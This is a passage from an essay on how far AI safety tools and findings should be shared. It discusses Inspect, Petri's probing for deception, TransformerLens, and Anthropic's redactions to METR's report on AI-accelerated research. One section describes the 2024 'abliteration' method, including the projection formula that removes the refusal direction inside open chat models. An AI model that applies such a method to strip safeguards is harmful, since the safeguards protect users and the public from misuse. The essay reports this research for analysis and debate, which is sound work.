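The case for wider scrutiny is also weaker here. Outsiders can test a finished model for dangerous behaviour without knowing which optimizer its developers used. They do need to know about methods that directly affect safety, such as training that teaches a model to hide its reasoning. A laboratory could disclose such methods to independent reviewers without publishing the rest.

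### Inspect and TransformerLens

Shared safety tools should be the easiest case, since Bostrom and his opponents both favour them. In May 2024, the British government's AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, released Inspect, a free program for testing AI models. A test in Inspect consists of a set of tasks, a procedure for attempting them (which may include tools such as a web browser), and a method of scoring the results. Inspect can run an AI agent's commands in an isolated environment so that they don't damage other systems, and it records each step. Another group can run the same test on a different model, or read the record to find out why an agent failed.

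Other organisations have built on Inspect. Anthropic used it to build Petri, which it published in October 2025. Petri uses one AI model to question another in invented situations and look for deception and other bad behaviour. In Petri's first trial, Anthropic tested 14 leading models from several companies with 111 starting instructions. In January 2026, METR switched to Inspect for measuring how long a task AI agents can complete, so it no longer had to maintain its own testing program that did much the same job.

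Inspect can also help developers make models more capable. The public collection of Inspect tests includes standard measures of programming and mathematics, and a developer can use any reliable test to choose between two versions of a model. It is unclear how much difference this makes, but small developers probably gain more than large laboratories, which already have their own test software. Inspect also lets governments and independent testers check a laboratory's results with the same code, which a private system can't offer.

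TransformerLens, which Neel Nanda released in 2022, lets people examine what happens inside a language model. Suppose a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". A researcher can record the numbers in one part of the model as it processes the Colosseum text, then copy them into the same part as it processes the Eiffel Tower text. If the answer changes to "Rome", that part probably carries information about the place.

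With tools like this, one person can do such an experiment on a free model in an afternoon. In 2023, Arthur Conmy and colleagues automated the search for the internal connections responsible for a model's behavior. In a small version of GPT-2, their method picked out 68 of about 32,000 connections as responsible for a simple comparison of numbers. Earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand, which suggests the automatic method worked.

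TransformerLens has also made it easier to remove safeguards. In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues studied why chat models refuse harmful requests. They averaged a model's internal numbers over harmful requests, did the same for harmless ones, and subtracted. The result gives a direction r, scaled to length 1. Replacing each internal state h by

h − (h·r)r

removes the part of h that points in that direction. This stopped most refusals in all 13 open models they tested. They published a demonstration that used TransformerLens, and hobbyists soon offered "abliterated" models, with the refusals removed, for download.

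The harm from this is probably limited, because people could already remove safeguards by training a model a little further. The work also gave safety researchers clear evidence of how fragile these safeguards were. Still, it only partly meets Bostrom's condition for sharing safety techniques.

Published findings from safety research can help capability work even without a shared tool. In 2022 Anthropic's researchers described induction heads, parts of a model that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and predict that the word that followed it then will come next. Later that year, Daniel Fu, Tri Dao and colleagues tested alternatives to attention on this skill to find out what they were missing, which helped them design H3, a forerunner of Mamba. Keeping the finding secret would have slowed that work, but it would also have slowed the many safety studies that have since built on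 induction heads.

### What Anthropic removed from METR's report

METR's study of Anthropic, which found that progress had roughly doubled, gives a rare view of what a leading laboratory thinks it should hide. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, according to thezvi. METR had seen data on improvements in pre-training, reinforcement learning and the use of chips, and on which employees had contributed to them. In a few cases, Anthropic considered information too sensitive to share even with METR.

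Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public. METR could say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether important findings depended on the missing material. Anthropic said it was removing information that "could accelerate other AI developers". In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing exactly what was driving the speedup risked showing others how to go faster. He argued that this would worsen the risks METR was worried about.

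This is close to Bostrom's racing argument, and Anthropic's choice of what to disclose roughly followed his suggestion. It let METR publish the estimated speedup and the conclusion that AI was probably responsible for most of it, but removed much of the explanation, including the analysis of possible bottlenecks. Learning how fast Anthropic is moving may alarm a competitor, but the explanation would save it work. For example, if only two of a rival's twenty promising ideas are any good, learning which two would spare it 90 per cent of the experiments.

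*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* examines an unusually large improvement in Anthropic's Mythos Preview model. Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human research, not to help from AI, but called the details "research-sensitive". It admitted that this attribution was its most direct evidence and also the part it could least support in public.

In both cases, Anthropic was protecting knowledge of what had worked. PyTorch and JAX can't be the secret, since competitors already have them, but some of the redacted material may concern private engineering, such as ways to get more out of each chip. The redactions are weaker evidence that the information would speed up rivals. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when the report came out, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, so it would have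 had reason to protect valuable secrets even if it weren't worried about a race.

Because of the redactions, outsiders can't check how METR reached its conclusions and have to rely on its judgement and independence. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another group with the same data might have reached a different conclusion. KSL reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from the companies it evaluates, though they give it access to their models.

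Anthropic's August risk report shows how much a public version can leave out. The public version said that AI was making research significantly faster, but not yet by a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version put the central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. The public wording was compatible with that number, but a reader could easily have imagined a much lower one. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but said they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

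A laboratory can show evidence to people it trusts without publishing it, as happened in METR's study. Seger and colleagues recommended controlled access for researchers and auditors as an alternative to releasing dangerous models. Deciding who qualifies is difficult. On 27 November 2026 Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee that had called for new AI safety laws, asked Anthropic for the full METR report. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland refused a week later. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard to verify and called this a trade-off that the company was still assessing.

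Byrne (2026) replied by letter the same day, writing that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies put competition ahead of public safety. He accepted that there was a case for not publishing the material, and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. A confidential copy would let people other than METR and Anthropic examine the evidence without giving competitors a roadmap, unless somebody leaked it.
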